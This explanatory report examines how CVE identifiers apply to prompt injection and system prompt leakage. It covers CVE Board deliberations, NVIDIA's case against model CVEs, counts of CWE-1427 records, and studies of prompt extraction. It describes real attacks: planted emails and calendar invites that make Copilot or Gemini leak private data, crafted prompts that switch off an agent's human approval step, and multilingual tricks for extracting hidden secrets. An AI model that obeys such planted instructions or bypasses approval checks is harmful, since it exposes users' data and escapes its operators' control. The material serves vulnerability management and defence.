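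The group was not close to that agreement. It had asked its members for their views on assignment and for specific cases in which they would assign an identifier. The CVE Board's minutes of 22 January 2025 describe the results as "surprisingly mixed" and as a sign of continuing difficulty in defining AI-related vulnerabilities. The minutes include neither figures nor the cases, so they don't show whether prompt injection divided the members more than, say, poisoned training data. A vendor's security team that sees its first prompt injection report is unlikely to find the answer more obvious than people who had volunteered to work on the problem.

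The group was also trying to agree on terms such as "model", "system", "architecture" and "parameters". These terms affect what goes in a CVE record, because a CNA has to name an affected product. For the email assistant, that could be the model, the harness or the whole service.

The group published a blog post on 18 February 2025, according to the CVE Board's minutes of 19 February 2025. Later Board minutes say that feedback was very limited, although readers liked the post's discussion of how companies deploy and integrate models. The group then turned to a playbook for triaging AI-related reports and assigning identifiers. According to the Board's minutes of 25 June 2025, the group had collected a sample of existing AI-related CVE records to work from, and a first draft was expected on 7 July.

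According to its minutes, the CVE Board discussed the draft playbook on 1 October 2025. The playbook was for organisations that release products containing AI, and it covered prompt injection as well as bugs in the code that loads model files. The group emphasized that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Board members wanted precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits, and hadn't decided whether to publish the result as a white paper or a blog post. They also broadly supported putting case studies of different kinds of CVEs on the programme's website.

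In the 14 months since then, the CVE Program doesn't appear to have published the playbook or any other official guidance on when a prompt injection deserves an identifier. It has partly shifted its attention to the use of AI to find flaws in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for its July 2026 forum on that subject. Some participants mentioned "prompt attacks" among the new risks they were seeing, but none of the follow-up actions concerned these attacks.

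Even without the playbook, the group's emphasis on applications is useful because it directs a CNA to examine what the email assistant allowed the model to do, as Thacker would. But "most" still allows for flaws in models, an exception that the chip maker NVIDIA has tried to narrow considerably.

### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

A model consists largely of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a file of weights should generally not receive a CVE identifier. The surrounding software loads the file, controls who can query the model and acts on its output, so NVIDIA expects to find the flaw and the patch there.

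NVIDIA sorts most proposed CVEs for models into three categories:

- Flaws in the application or framework around the model, such as careless handling of user sessions. These can have CVE identifiers, but for the software.
- Supply chain problems, such as tampered weights or a compromised download site. NVIDIA would mostly track these through checks on where files and data came from.
- Statistical behaviours, such as memorizing training data or responding badly to hostile input. NVIDIA doesn't consider these vulnerabilities and expects application developers to design around them.

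For any remaining case, NVIDIA proposes two questions. Has the model failed at its intended function of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property? Is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it, instead of restating that all models are vulnerable to a known kind of attack? NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no.

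NVIDIA compares prompts that get around a model's controls to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time by asking carefully chosen questions. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that let the attacker ask. In NVIDIA's view, the model likewise applies its weights as trained, and the application has failed to detect or limit the hostile input.

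NVIDIA opposes a CVE record that names the underlying model as the affected product. If anything, its argument supports giving the email assistant an identifier, since the assistant is an application and planted text can make it send mail to a stranger. NVIDIA's reasoning is also more convincing for "limit" than for "detect", given David C's doubts about filters.

NVIDIA's two questions are stricter than the CVE Program's own rules. The rules' clauses on insecure default settings show that a product can work exactly as designed and still have a vulnerability. The rules also recommend an identifier where no fix exists, whereas NVIDIA describes CVEs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". That description is persuasive about what makes a record useful, but a CNA that refused an identifier because of it would be adding a condition that isn't in the rules.

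NVIDIA allows one narrow exception, for a model whose training data an attacker has poisoned so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour. It accepts that such a model may warrant a CVE identifier because the resulting weights are distinct and can be tracked, although it thinks supply-chain checks will often work better.

The best reply relies on this exception. Suppose a training mistake makes version 3 of a model treat any text that follows the words "administrator note" in an email as if the developer had written it. Version 2 didn't have this flaw, and the model's maker removes it in version 3.1 by retraining. The harness is the same for all three versions. A company that runs version 3 needs to know that its copy has the flaw and that new weights remove it, and a CVE record can provide that information.

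That case seems to pass both of NVIDIA's tests. The model was supposed to give the developer's instructions priority over the text of an email and failed, and the failure is specific to one version. Like a company running deliberately poisoned weights, this company has a model with a trigger and needs a different model, even if the trigger arose by accident. A single record for the model would also reach every application built on version 3, including those whose developers can't retrain anything and might not think to look for the problem.

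NVIDIA could answer that real models rarely differ so clearly between versions. More often, a retrained model still follows some planted instructions, though fewer than its predecessor did. No version is clearly affected or clearly fixed, so a CVE record would need an arbitrary threshold. This is a good objection to assigning an identifier to a model's general susceptibility to prompt injection, and the clause on imperfect defences supports it if training against injection counts as such a defence. The objection is much weaker for a trigger that works reliably on one version and not on the next.

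The Board's early workshop took the broader position that flaws in language models can receive identifiers, and the working group's later remark about applications was about how often flaws occur in them. Neither excludes the model in this example. NVIDIA's advice is a sensible starting point for a CNA that has to name a product, as long as the CNA is willing to name the model when only a new model will fix the flaw.

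### Four versions of the email assistant

The rules can be applied to four versions of the assistant. Two can read the user's whole mailbox, while the other two read only public newsletters and have no private data in the prompt. In each pair, customers install one version on their own machines and the company hosts the other. All four load images from any server, and a stranger has planted a passage in something each one reads.

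| Version | Likely result of the attack | Is it a vulnerability? | Case for an identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed, reads the mailbox | Private mail reaches the stranger | Yes | Very strong: customers must install an update |
| Hosted, reads the mailbox | Private mail reaches the stranger | Yes | Strong: the harm may be significant, and customers may need to check what leaked |
| Installed, reads only newsletters | A false summary and a minor privacy loss | The CNA decides | Moderate if the CNA says yes, since customers must install an update |
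| Hosted, reads only newsletters | A false summary and a minor privacy loss | The CNA decides | Weak unless the flaw becomes public |

The installed assistant that reads the mailbox fits the CVE list well, even though the attack began with an English sentence. As with the GitLab flaw, customers can install a fixed version.

In the hosted version, the flaw and the harm are the same, but the company has more freedom to decide whether to assign an identifier. It could argue against one because it fixed the servers within a day, found no sign of an attack and required no action from customers. A CNA that follows the secretariat's advice would assign an identifier anyway, because a stranger could have read private correspondence. The record would carry the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag, unless the company also sold an installed copy with the same flaw.

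In the two newsletter versions, the privacy loss comes from the image. When the window requests it from the stranger's server, the stranger learns roughly when somebody opened the summary and from which internet address. A CNA might consider that a small breach of confidentiality or dismiss it as something that happens all over the web. The false summary again raises the question of integrity, and the answer may depend on what the product is for. A wrong sentence about a gardening newsletter is a nuisance, but if an investment firm's software trades on the summaries, a wrong sentence could cost money, and a CNA would have more reason to see a security impact.

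Publicity could matter more than any of this for the hosted newsletter version. If the company privately considers the flaw a real but trivial vulnerability, it can repair the window without disclosing anything. If a researcher publishes the flaw the day before the repair, the company should assign an identifier, and if it refuses, a Root has to look at the case. Whether a minor flaw in a hosted product has a CVE record is therefore weak evidence of how safe the product is.

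The CVE Program explicitly leaves these decisions to the CNA. The CNA judges, among other things, whether the evidence is sufficient, whether someone has violated an implicit security policy, whether fixes are independent, whether the potential harm is significant, and whether other people need to act or assess their risk. CNAs should consult others about unusual cases. If a CNA still can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should "err on the side of assignment", so that people at least have a name for the issue they are discussing.

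That last recommendation helps a researcher only when the CNA admits to being unsure. The vendor usually decides first, and if it is confident that a false summary isn't a vulnerability, the recommendation doesn't apply. The CVE Program must consider changing its rules if a consensus develops around such a "Vulnerability-like" issue. Until the rules change, identical reports about two competing assistants could produce a CVE record for only one of them.

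## Which prompt injection flaws have received CVE identifiers?

CNAs have assigned CVE identifiers to at least several dozen prompt injection flaws, mostly in software that customers can install. Nobody has an exact total, because CVE records have no field for whether an attack went through a language model, and CNAs often classify a prompt injection by what it led to, such as command injection.

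### Estimates for AI flaws in general

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. That is too many to read by hand, so Maugeri built a classifier from several AI agents using an actor-critic pattern, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. The agents sorted the CVEs into three categories: unrelated to AI, AI supply chain, and adversarial AI.

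The supply chain category covers traditional flaws in software for building or running AI, such as a model server that lets a stranger read any file on the machine. The adversarial AI category covers attacks on a model's behaviour or training, so prompt injection belongs there.

About 1.57% of the CVEs, or roughly 2,010, were related to AI. About 1,340 of these (1.05% of the sample) were supply chain flaws and 670 (0.52%) were adversarial. The 670 is a very loose upper estimate for prompt injection because it also includes attacks such as poisoning a model's training data. Maugeri found that disclosures of adversarial flaws increased from 2024 onward.

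With shares this small, even a low error rate in the classifier could change the result a lot. If it wrongly labelled one in every 200 ordinary CVEs as adversarial AI, it would produce about 630 false cases. It could also miss real cases, since a CVE description may be only a sentence or two long and never mention a model. Maugeri recommends giving the classifier full security advisories and CWE data as well, and using more advanced language models.

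The security company Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counted far more, with 6,086 AI vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2025. According to Black Kite's *The AI Factor*, more than 2,100 of them were CVEs from 2025, or 4.42% of all CVEs that year. Part of the gap comes from the years covered, because AI flaws have become more common. But Trend Micro's total for 2025 alone is higher than Maugeri's for the whole period, so the two must also differ in what they count as an AI flaw or in how many they detect.

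### Records that cite CWE-1427

A narrower count covers only records under CWE-1427, MITRE's number for prompt injection. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 records in mid-November 2026, the newest from 11 November. GCVE's page of the same name, in a related database, listed 19 in mid-October, and a spring list of CWE-1427 records had only seven.

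The list grew by half in a month, partly because the security company VulnCheck, which is a CNA, was catching up with older disclosures. The growth therefore doesn't mean that prompt injection became 50% more common. VulnCheck assigned at least four of the ten new identifiers, and some of the flaws were already public. A flaw in Vibe-Trading, an AI agent for financial trading, became public on 29 July and received its CVE record on 21 October. A flaw in Context7, which supplies documentation to AI coding tools, became public in March and received its record in August.

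Other trackers have different totals. vuln.today's page on CWE-1427 had only 17 records in November, and it left out two Amazon records that CIRCL included. A quoted count should therefore include its date and database.

At least one of the 29 records doesn't seem to involve a language model. It covers an installer from Johnson Controls, a maker of building equipment. An attacker can make the installer load the wrong file because of the order in which it searches folders. That weakness is usually numbered CWE-427, so CWE-1427 is probably a typo. In another record, for an editor called Lavish, the main flaw is that any website the user visits can read files on the user's computer. The website could also send text to the user's AI agent, and the record cites CWE-1427 along with three other weaknesses.

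### Why the count is too low

These errors are small compared with the number of prompt injections that have other labels. One example is CVE-2024-5565, the chart-drawing library flaw in which a prompt injection led to code injection.

By Thacker's reasoning, a CNA isn't wrong to file this flaw under code injection, but anyone who searches for CWE-1427 will then miss the record. MITRE cites CVE-2024-5565 as an example of CWE-1427, yet the spring list of seven did not include it.

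The other three examples in CVE Find's copy of MITRE's entry (2024) were missing too. They concern a framework that an attacker could force to fetch data from any web address, the email-analysis product that leaked its system prompts (CVE-2024-5184), and a business dashboard that an attacker could make run code. All four have identifiers from 2023 or 2024, but MITRE did not publish the category until November 2024, and the CNAs evidently did not go back to add it.

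Age doesn't explain every omission. The spring list also left out the best-known prompt injection with a CVE identifier, the "EchoLeak" flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which became public in June 2025.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components for AI software. Five security researchers read the descriptions, demonstrations and patches to determine whether each attack needed a language model to do something. Only 41 did, and the rest were mostly ordinary bugs in AI software, such as running hidden code when loading a model file.

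About 27 of the 41 (65.9%) had one of four older CWE numbers for injecting code, commands, database queries or input in general. These labels describe the last step of the attack fairly well. In 20 cases the product ran code or expressions that the model had generated, and in seven it ran a database query. In another seven, the model chose a tool or filled in the details of an action. The 41 may not all be prompt injections in the strict sense, but an attacker can reach most of the mechanisms through the prompt.

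In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's database of security advisories for open-source packages and found 295 from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. They excluded advisories for packages with no real connection to language models, which left 260, and drew a random sample of 100. Two of the researchers labelled each sampled advisory with OWASP's 2025 risk categories.

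Prompt injection applied to 18 of the 100 advisories. Five of those carried the CWE number for command injection, and four carried the number for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in a website visitor's browser. Ten of the 18 also involved unsafe handling of the model's output, and ten involved excessive agency.

If the sample is representative, about 47 of the 260 advisories involved prompt injection, or between 30 and 70 allowing for chance. The spring list has seven CWE-1427 records, six of them from the same 13 months. The comparison is rough because some GitHub advisories have no CVE identifier and some CVE records concern software outside GitHub's database. Even so, a search for CWE-1427 records from that period would probably have found well under half of the prompt injections with public advisories.

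The missing label matters little to an administrator whose scanner matches products and versions, but more to a company that wants to know how often prompt injection causes damage, or to a standards body that uses CVE data to rank weaknesses. CNAs could fix much of the problem by citing the weaknesses at both ends of the chain, as one did in the Lavish record.

### Six flaws with identifiers

Individual CVE records show more about CNAs' decisions than the totals do. These six cover a range of products and assigners, and all but the Copilot record cite CWE-1427.

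| Product and identifier | What an attacker could do | Assigner | Score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | Read a private issue, which is a discussion page in a software project | GitLab | 6.4 | Versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2025-32711 | Take a user's private files | Microsoft | 9.3 | On Microsoft's servers |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-18733 | Run commands on the computer that hosts an AI agent | Amazon | 8.8 | Version 0.8.0 |
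| MoviePilot, CVE-2026-77931 | Run commands on the computer that hosts the program | VulnCheck | 8.8 | No fixed version on the record |
| Windsurf, CVE-2025-36730 | Give instructions to a coding assistant through a file's name | Tenable | 4.6* | No fixed version on the record |
| Millie chatbot, CVE-2026-4399 | Get forbidden or off-topic answers | INCIBE | 8.7* | Version 3.6.0, according to the record |

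*Scored with version 4.0 of CVSS. The other scores use version 3.1.

The GitLab flaw is a straightforward case. A bounty hunter reported it through HackerOne, a platform for such reports. CIRCL's copy of the record shows that GitLab reserved the identifier in April 2024. GitLab published the record ten months later and listed three fixed versions in it. Companies that run their own copy of GitLab needed this information because they had to install one of those versions.

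GitLab has since assigned identifiers to two prompt injection flaws its own employees found. One, in July 2026, let a user see information from other people's projects through the AI code reviewer. The other, in October, could lead an AI agent to run commands under another user's name. As far as the records show, no outside researcher was waiting to publish either flaw, but a vendor whose customers install updates still has a practical reason to give such flaws identifiers.

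EchoLeak is the closest real counterpart to the hosted email assistant. It affected Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its office software, which could read a user's mail and files. According to the security blog Hive Security, a stranger sent the user an email, and Copilot leaked files from OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams when it later processed that email while summarizing the mailbox. The user didn't have to open the message or click anything. Microsoft fixed the service itself, so customers had no update to install, but the harm was serious enough to justify a record under the CVE Program's rules.

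Amazon's Strands Agents Tools is a package that lets AI agents do things such as run commands. Normally a person has to approve each command. According to GCVE's copy of the CVE record, a crafted prompt could switch off this approval step. Amazon released a fix and published the record on 3 August 2026. On 25 August it published a second record, for a similar way around the approval step in a tool that runs Python code. A third followed on 28 October, for a tool that was supposed to hide passwords and keys but could be made to show them. Amazon told customers to replace any credentials the tool might have exposed.

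Each flaw had its own fix, so the three identifiers match the rule on counting. They also fit Thacker's argument, because Amazon changed the tools in all three cases. An agent built with the repaired package may follow planted instructions as readily as before, but it can't do as much damage through those tools.

MoviePilot, which manages film collections, lets a model run commands on the host computer. An attacker could trigger such commands by planting text in a web page or in the description of a download. VulnCheck titled the CVE record "Command Injection" but filed it under CWE-1427, the reverse of the usual practice. The record lists every version up to 3.1.5 as affected and gives no fixed version.

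The Windsurf record comes close to describing the flaw as the model following injected instructions. Tenable, a security company and a CNA, reported that the editor added a file's name to the prompt, and that the assistant could follow instructions written in that name. The record doesn't describe any specific damage. Tenable rated the possible effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, which explains the modest score.

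### Scores that are hard to compare

Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, assigned a CVE identifier to a flaw in the Millie chatbot after a researcher got the chatbot to ignore its restrictions. An attacker could obtain "prohibited information" and use the chatbot for unrelated tasks at the expense of its maker, 1millionbot. INCIBE rated the loss of confidentiality as high, although the record doesn't identify any private data that the attacker could read. This rating gives the flaw a higher score than the GitLab flaw, which exposed private discussions.

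The record also lists version 3.6.0 both as affected and as the version in which the company fixed the flaw, so a customer relying on the record couldn't tell whether that version was safe.

Some of the difference in scores comes from CVSS itself. Amazon scored its first two Strands flaws, which are similar, under CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0. The first got 8.8 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0, while the second got 8.1 and 9.2, so which one looks worse depends on the version. Amazon judged that only the first attack needed some action by a user, and the two versions weigh that factor and others differently.

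NIST has narrowed its priorities for the NVD, which makes outside corrections less likely. None of the 17 records on vuln.today's list is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

### Flaws without an identifier

In January 2026, The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, reported a flaw in Google's assistant Gemini that resembles EchoLeak. Researchers at Miggo Security hid instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the recipient later asked Gemini an ordinary question about the day's meetings, Gemini also wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event. With many companies' settings, the attacker could read that event. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

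The Gemini flaw doesn't appear to have a CVE identifier. The Hacker News article that covered it gave five identifiers for flaws in other products, including the coding tool Cursor, but none for this one. The article could have omitted the identifier, or Google could have added one later.

If Google assigned no identifier, the CVE list includes EchoLeak but omits a similar flaw. Both products are hosted services from companies that are CNAs. Both attacks exposed private information after a stranger sent something to the user, and both vendors could repair the flaw without their customers' help. EchoLeak reached more kinds of data, but a calendar can reveal a planned merger or a medical appointment. Since Miggo published the flaw, the CVE Program's rules would recommend an identifier for it too.

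Flaws in installed software can also go without CVE identifiers. *LLMSmith*, an earlier study, looked for ways a prompt could make an AI framework run code, and *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) reports that it found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. Eleven of the vulnerabilities received CVE identifiers. The other nine may include flaws that a CNA considered duplicates, that a developer rejected, or that someone fixed without requesting an identifier, so they are weaker evidence than a matched pair like EchoLeak and the Gemini flaw.

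### What the listed flaws have in common

Almost all of a group of 21 of the CWE-1427 records on CIRCL and GCVE concern software that customers can install or run on their own servers. Records are most useful to customers for this kind of software, but researchers can also test it more easily, especially when its code is public. The studies by Ma and colleagues and by Shifat and colleagues looked only at open-source software. The scarcity of records for hosted services is therefore poor evidence that those services have fewer prompt injection flaws.

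The effect of the attack also matters. In at least 14 of the 21 records, an attacker could run code or commands, or read private data. Two more involve changing a product's configuration files. Only the Millie record is mainly about what a chatbot says, and even there the attacker is the person chatting. None of the 21 describes a stranger planting a false statement in someone else's summary, so a CNA that received a report of the email assistant's false summary would have little precedent for giving that flaw a CVE identifier.

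Whether a vendor is a CNA seems to matter less than one might expect. Vendors assigned 11 of the 21 identifiers to their own products. Salesforce assigned four of these, for two tools that developers install, and published them all on the same day in November 2025. It didn't score them, so CISA staff added scores between 5.3 and 6.5. Outside organisations such as VulnCheck, Tenable and INCIBE assigned the other ten, so even a small developer that has never applied to be a CNA can have its product listed.

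The bigger difference is in the fixes. Ten of the 11 records from vendors give a version that is no longer affected. The exception is the Johnson Controls record, which probably isn't about prompt injection anyway. Of the ten records from outside organisations, five give no fixed version. A vendor can hold its record back until the update is ready, as GitLab apparently did for ten months, whereas an outside CNA may publish because the vendor hasn't responded. (A missing version doesn't prove that no fix exists. The CNA may simply not have heard of it.)

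Outsiders have less influence over whether a flaw in a hosted service gets a CVE identifier when the vendor is a CNA, because they can't easily examine the product and the vendor decides first. EchoLeak shows that such a vendor may assign an identifier to a serious flaw even when customers have nothing to install, but the Gemini case suggests that another vendor may not assign one to a similar flaw.

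Two records, Millie's and CVE-2026-126767, are exceptions of the opposite kind because they list flaws with little demonstrated harm. CVE-2026-126767 is the newest of the 29 and concerns REMS, a product from OpsTree Solutions for monitoring computer systems. A logged-in user could get its chat assistant to reveal the hidden system prompt. VulnCheck scored the flaw 4.3 under CVSS 3.1 and mentions only one further harm, that the prompt could help someone design other injections.

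## Does a leaked system prompt deserve a listing of its own?

The REMS record describes little harm beyond the disclosure of a system prompt. OWASP added a category for such disclosures, LLM07 System Prompt Leakage, in its 2025 edition. But OWASP also tells developers in that entry not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control. If the prompt was never a secret, it isn't obvious what harm leaking it does.

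### What the 2025 entry treats as the risk

OWASP attributes the damage from a leaked system prompt to mistakes the developer made earlier. The developer might have put something sensitive in the prompt, such as a password or the connection string that software uses to log in to a database, or relied on the prompt for a job that belongs in ordinary software, such as checking who may read a record. An attacker who reads the prompt discovers the mistake, but OWASP writes that disclosure itself "does not present the real risk".

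Suppose the email assistant's prompt tells the model to search colleagues' mailboxes only when an administrator asks, and nothing else enforces this. A user can claim to be an administrator without having seen the prompt. OWASP points out that attackers can work out many of an application's restrictions by using it and watching what it refuses. Keeping this instruction secret would therefore do little to protect the mailboxes, whereas a permission check in the harness would protect them even if the whole prompt leaked.

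OWASP's precautions mostly follow from this. It recommends that developers keep secrets out of the prompt, enforce permissions outside the model, and have an independent system inspect the model's output. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the privileges its task requires.

Some of the entry's examples fit this reasoning poorly. In one, a bank chatbot's prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. OWASP writes that such rules should stay confidential and that attackers could use them to get around the bank's controls. But a customer who knows the limit still can't exceed it if the payment system enforces it. If only the chatbot enforces it, a customer may get past it without knowing the figure. The example treats an internal rule as a secret, which OWASP advises against at the start of the same entry.

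The title has a similar problem, because it refers to the leak while most of the advice is about what the developer put in the prompt. A developer who reads only the title may tell the model not to reveal its prompt, and there is good evidence that this doesn't work.

### How often prompts leak, and what they contain

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and told it never to reveal the code, even in poetry, translations or games. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then talked 296 of the models into revealing it. The researchers had not finished testing 50 of the other 67 and discarded the remaining 17, so those 67 can't be counted as successful defences.

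Switching languages helped attacks succeed. After the researchers added four newer models, 170 of the 300 successful attacks involved a language other than English, most often French. Each success shows only that the attack worked on a model at least once. The code was a meaningless string that the prompt did not present as a password, so the result may not apply exactly to real credentials.

Serpa and colleagues planted their own secret, so their test can't show what developers put in prompts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They sent each attack ten times. Without confirmation from the developer, they counted a leak only if consistent text appeared in at least seven of ten attempts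 and two researchers agreed. A model could in principle repeat the same invented prompt seven times, so the developers' confirmations are the stronger evidence.

By this measure 1,064 of the applications leaked, or 89%. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions in their prompts that forbade disclosure.

| What the leaked prompts contained | Share | Approximate number of applications |
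|---|---|---|
| The application's task and operating rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as how it calls its tools | 5.1% | 54 |
| Private documents from its knowledge base | 4.7% | 50 |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules for defending the underlying model | 0.8% | 9 |

One of the 17 applications with access secrets was a popular travel planner. Its developer had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt so that the model could plan routes, and anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. Access secrets also include private service addresses and system identifiers, so fewer than 17 applications may have exposed a working key.

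### Is a separate category worth having?

These figures partly support a listing, because credentials do end up in prompts and many developers evidently believe an instruction can keep a prompt hidden. A category with its own name might reach those developers before they build anything.

Other OWASP categories already cover much of what a separate listing would address. Exposed credentials fall under Sensitive Information Disclosure, a tool with too much power falls under Excessive Agency, and the request that extracts the prompt is a prompt injection. That leaves mostly the wording of the prompt, which OWASP tells developers not to treat as secret. Since the list has only ten places, this is a serious argument for merging the entry into the related ones.

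However, developers may not find the warning under the neighbouring category, sensitive information disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes such disclosure as typically occurring when users accidentally enter personal data or credentials that the model later reveals. A developer who deliberately pastes a key into a prompt on the company's own server may not recognise the mistake in that description. A separate entry can therefore still be useful as design advice, even though the categories overlap.

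A second argument for a listing is that leaked instructions help with later attacks. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in the coding assistant Windsurf, different from the file-name flaw that Tenable reported. Attackers could use details from the leaked prompt to misuse a tool for reading web addresses and steal configuration files, which often hold passwords. The leak made the tool easier to find and target, but securing the tool would have stopped the theft even if the prompt had stayed public.

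The standard reply is therefore to move the secret out of the prompt, fix the tool and stop worrying about leaks. This works well for a password, because the harness can log in to the database for the model, but the instructions themselves must stay in the model's input for it to follow them. Many applications in the GPT Store consist of little more than a well-written prompt, and Yang and colleagues found that every leaked prompt contained enough of the application's logic for a competitor to reconstruct or copy it. The wording is the valuable part of those applications, and OWASP's advice amounts to accepting that others can read it.

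Such developers can make extraction harder. Yang and colleagues found that a model's attention drifts from the instruction not to disclose the prompt towards the attacker's request as it starts to answer. Their defence adds a short sequence of learned numerical values after the instruction to pull the attention back. In their tests, it leaked about as little as the best existing defences and kept the applications over 33% more usable on average. Promptfoo's *Black-Box System Prompt Leakage in Real-World LLM Applications* reports that the researchers do not present it as a complete guarantee and expect it may weaken against attackers who adapt. A developer who uses it should therefore still assume that the prompt may leak.

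### From system prompts to hidden context

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the 2026 edition replaced the entry with LLM08, Hidden Context Exposure, which also covers tool descriptions, text retrieved from policy documents and developers' instructions. For the email assistant, this could include the instructions for its search tool or a company policy on which messages to archive.

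Invicti explains that OWASP now treats exposure as something that makes other risks worse. Someone who knows the assistant's rules can write a better injection, and someone who knows its tools can try to misuse a particular one. Invicti adds that a password in the hidden context counts as sensitive information disclosure in its own right, so in the new entry OWASP openly accepts the overlap that critics could hold against the old one.

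The new entry also has a severity scale that runs from informational to critical. According to *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag, an exposure is informational if the context holds no secrets and no security-relevant logic. It is critical if the context holds credentials, or if the application relies on secrecy to decide who may do what, and an attacker can go on to steal data widely or gain higher privileges in a connected system. The 2025 entry made the same distinction in its text but had no way to mark a leak as harmless.

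This is a better account of the problem, but it makes the category's name less informative. A report labelled LLM08 might concern a rule about greetings or a password to the customer database, and a security team that sorts reports by category would have to open each one to tell which. Thacker made a similar complaint about reports labelled "prompt injection".

The wider scope also creates a difficulty at the lower end, because the entry covers context that an attacker infers or reconstructs as well as text the model recites. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, welcomes this because attackers often begin by mapping an application, asking what the assistant can do, which tools it has and which requests it will refuse. In research on more than 170 assistants, Meiri's team at the internet security company Akamai found that some resisted direct requests for sensitive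 data but still described their tools and limits.

Akamai sells a firewall for AI applications and was about to add a detector for this kind of probing, so it has a commercial interest in the category. The evidence that attackers gain from such answers is still plausible. But ordinary users ask the same questions, and an assistant that refuses to explain what it can do serves them poorly. SecureFlag says exposure matters for security when it materially increases what an attacker can do. By that test, telling a user that the assistant can search mail is harmless, but revealing an undocumented command that forwards an entire mailbox may not be.

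### What CVE records treat as the flaw

A CVE record needs a flaw in a particular product, so whether disclosure alone is enough becomes a more pressing question. CVE-2024-5184, the record most often cited for a leaked prompt, is a less clear example than its reputation suggests, because the leak was one possible result of prompt injection. The record, which GCVE (2024) reproduces under the title "Prompt Injection in EmailGPT", concerns a service and browser extension that helps people write messages in Gmail. A user could submit a prompt that took over the service's logic, and could then make it reveal its standard built-in prompts, carry out unwanted instructions, or both.

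Alshehri (2024), who discovered the EmailGPT flaw, listed three kinds of harm in *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory*. Only the leak of intellectual property clearly involves the system prompt. The other two, denial of service and financial loss, would remain even if the product's operator published the prompt, because an attacker could still send repeated requests to a model that the operator paid for by use. The advisory also links to the product's public code. If that code includes the built-in prompts, anyone could have read them without attacking the service.

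The severity scores also reflect more than the leak. Synopsys, the software company that assigned the identifier, gave the flaw 6.5 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.5 under version 4.0. The NVD gave it 9.1 under version 3.1 because its staff judged that attackers could reach the service over the internet and seriously disrupt it. All three scores assume a high loss of confidentiality, although the prompts are the only private data the record identifies.

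Synopsys filed the flaw under CWE-74, the general category for injection, and the record lists no fixed version. Alshehri tried to contact the developers three times between February and May 2024 and got no reply, so the advisory recommended removing the product. That advice was useful, but it concerned an unfixed injection flaw, which makes the record a weak precedent for listing a leaked prompt by itself.

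Two records for Open WebUI, a self-hosted platform that gives an organisation's staff access to AI models, are much better precedents. NVD's *CVE-2026-45387 Detail* (2026) describes a permissions flaw that let members of a group read a model's system prompt when an administrator had only allowed them to use the model. Corgea's *Open WebUI* explains that the platform correctly left the model out of the list of models a member could edit, but returned its full details, including the prompt, to any member who requested it by its identifier. The developers fixed this in version 0.9.5.

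The second flaw was simpler. When an ordinary user logged in, the browser requested a list of models, and the server's reply included the system prompts that administrators had written, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45351* (2026). Version 0.8.9 fixed it. The first flaw scored 4.3 and the second 6.5, although both exposed similar text.

Both flaws were in ordinary software, which sent the prompt to the wrong person without any prompt injection. The developers could fix them completely. The platform's customers write their own prompts, so the developers can't know whether a given prompt contains sensitive information. It is therefore reasonable to treat any failure of the permission system as a vulnerability, whatever the prompt contains.

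GitLab's *CVE-2026-45387* (2026) reproduces the first advisory's reasoning, that users may consider their prompts confidential, followed by a link to OWASP's LLM07:2025. The advisory for the second flaw, in GCVE's *GHSA-JH9G-8JQW-M2QX* (2026), cites the same entry. Both used it to support treating disclosure as a security issue, even though OWASP had written there that disclosure isn't the real risk, so the category's title seems to have had more influence than its text.

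A vendor could instead cite the text to argue that a leak isn't a vulnerability under the CVE Program's definition. The vendor would say that if the best-known guidance tells every developer to assume that hidden context is discoverable, there is no security policy, even an implicit one, of hiding it from the person chatting with the model. This argument is fairly strong against the REMS record but has little force against the Open WebUI records, because an access setting is an explicit policy on who can read what.

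### Four leaks from the email assistant

Suppose a user gets the email assistant to recite its hidden context. The table lists four things that context might contain, each assumed to appear alone.

| What leaks | Place in OWASP's 2026 list | Could it support a CVE identifier? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write briefly and politely | Hidden context exposure, informational at most | No |
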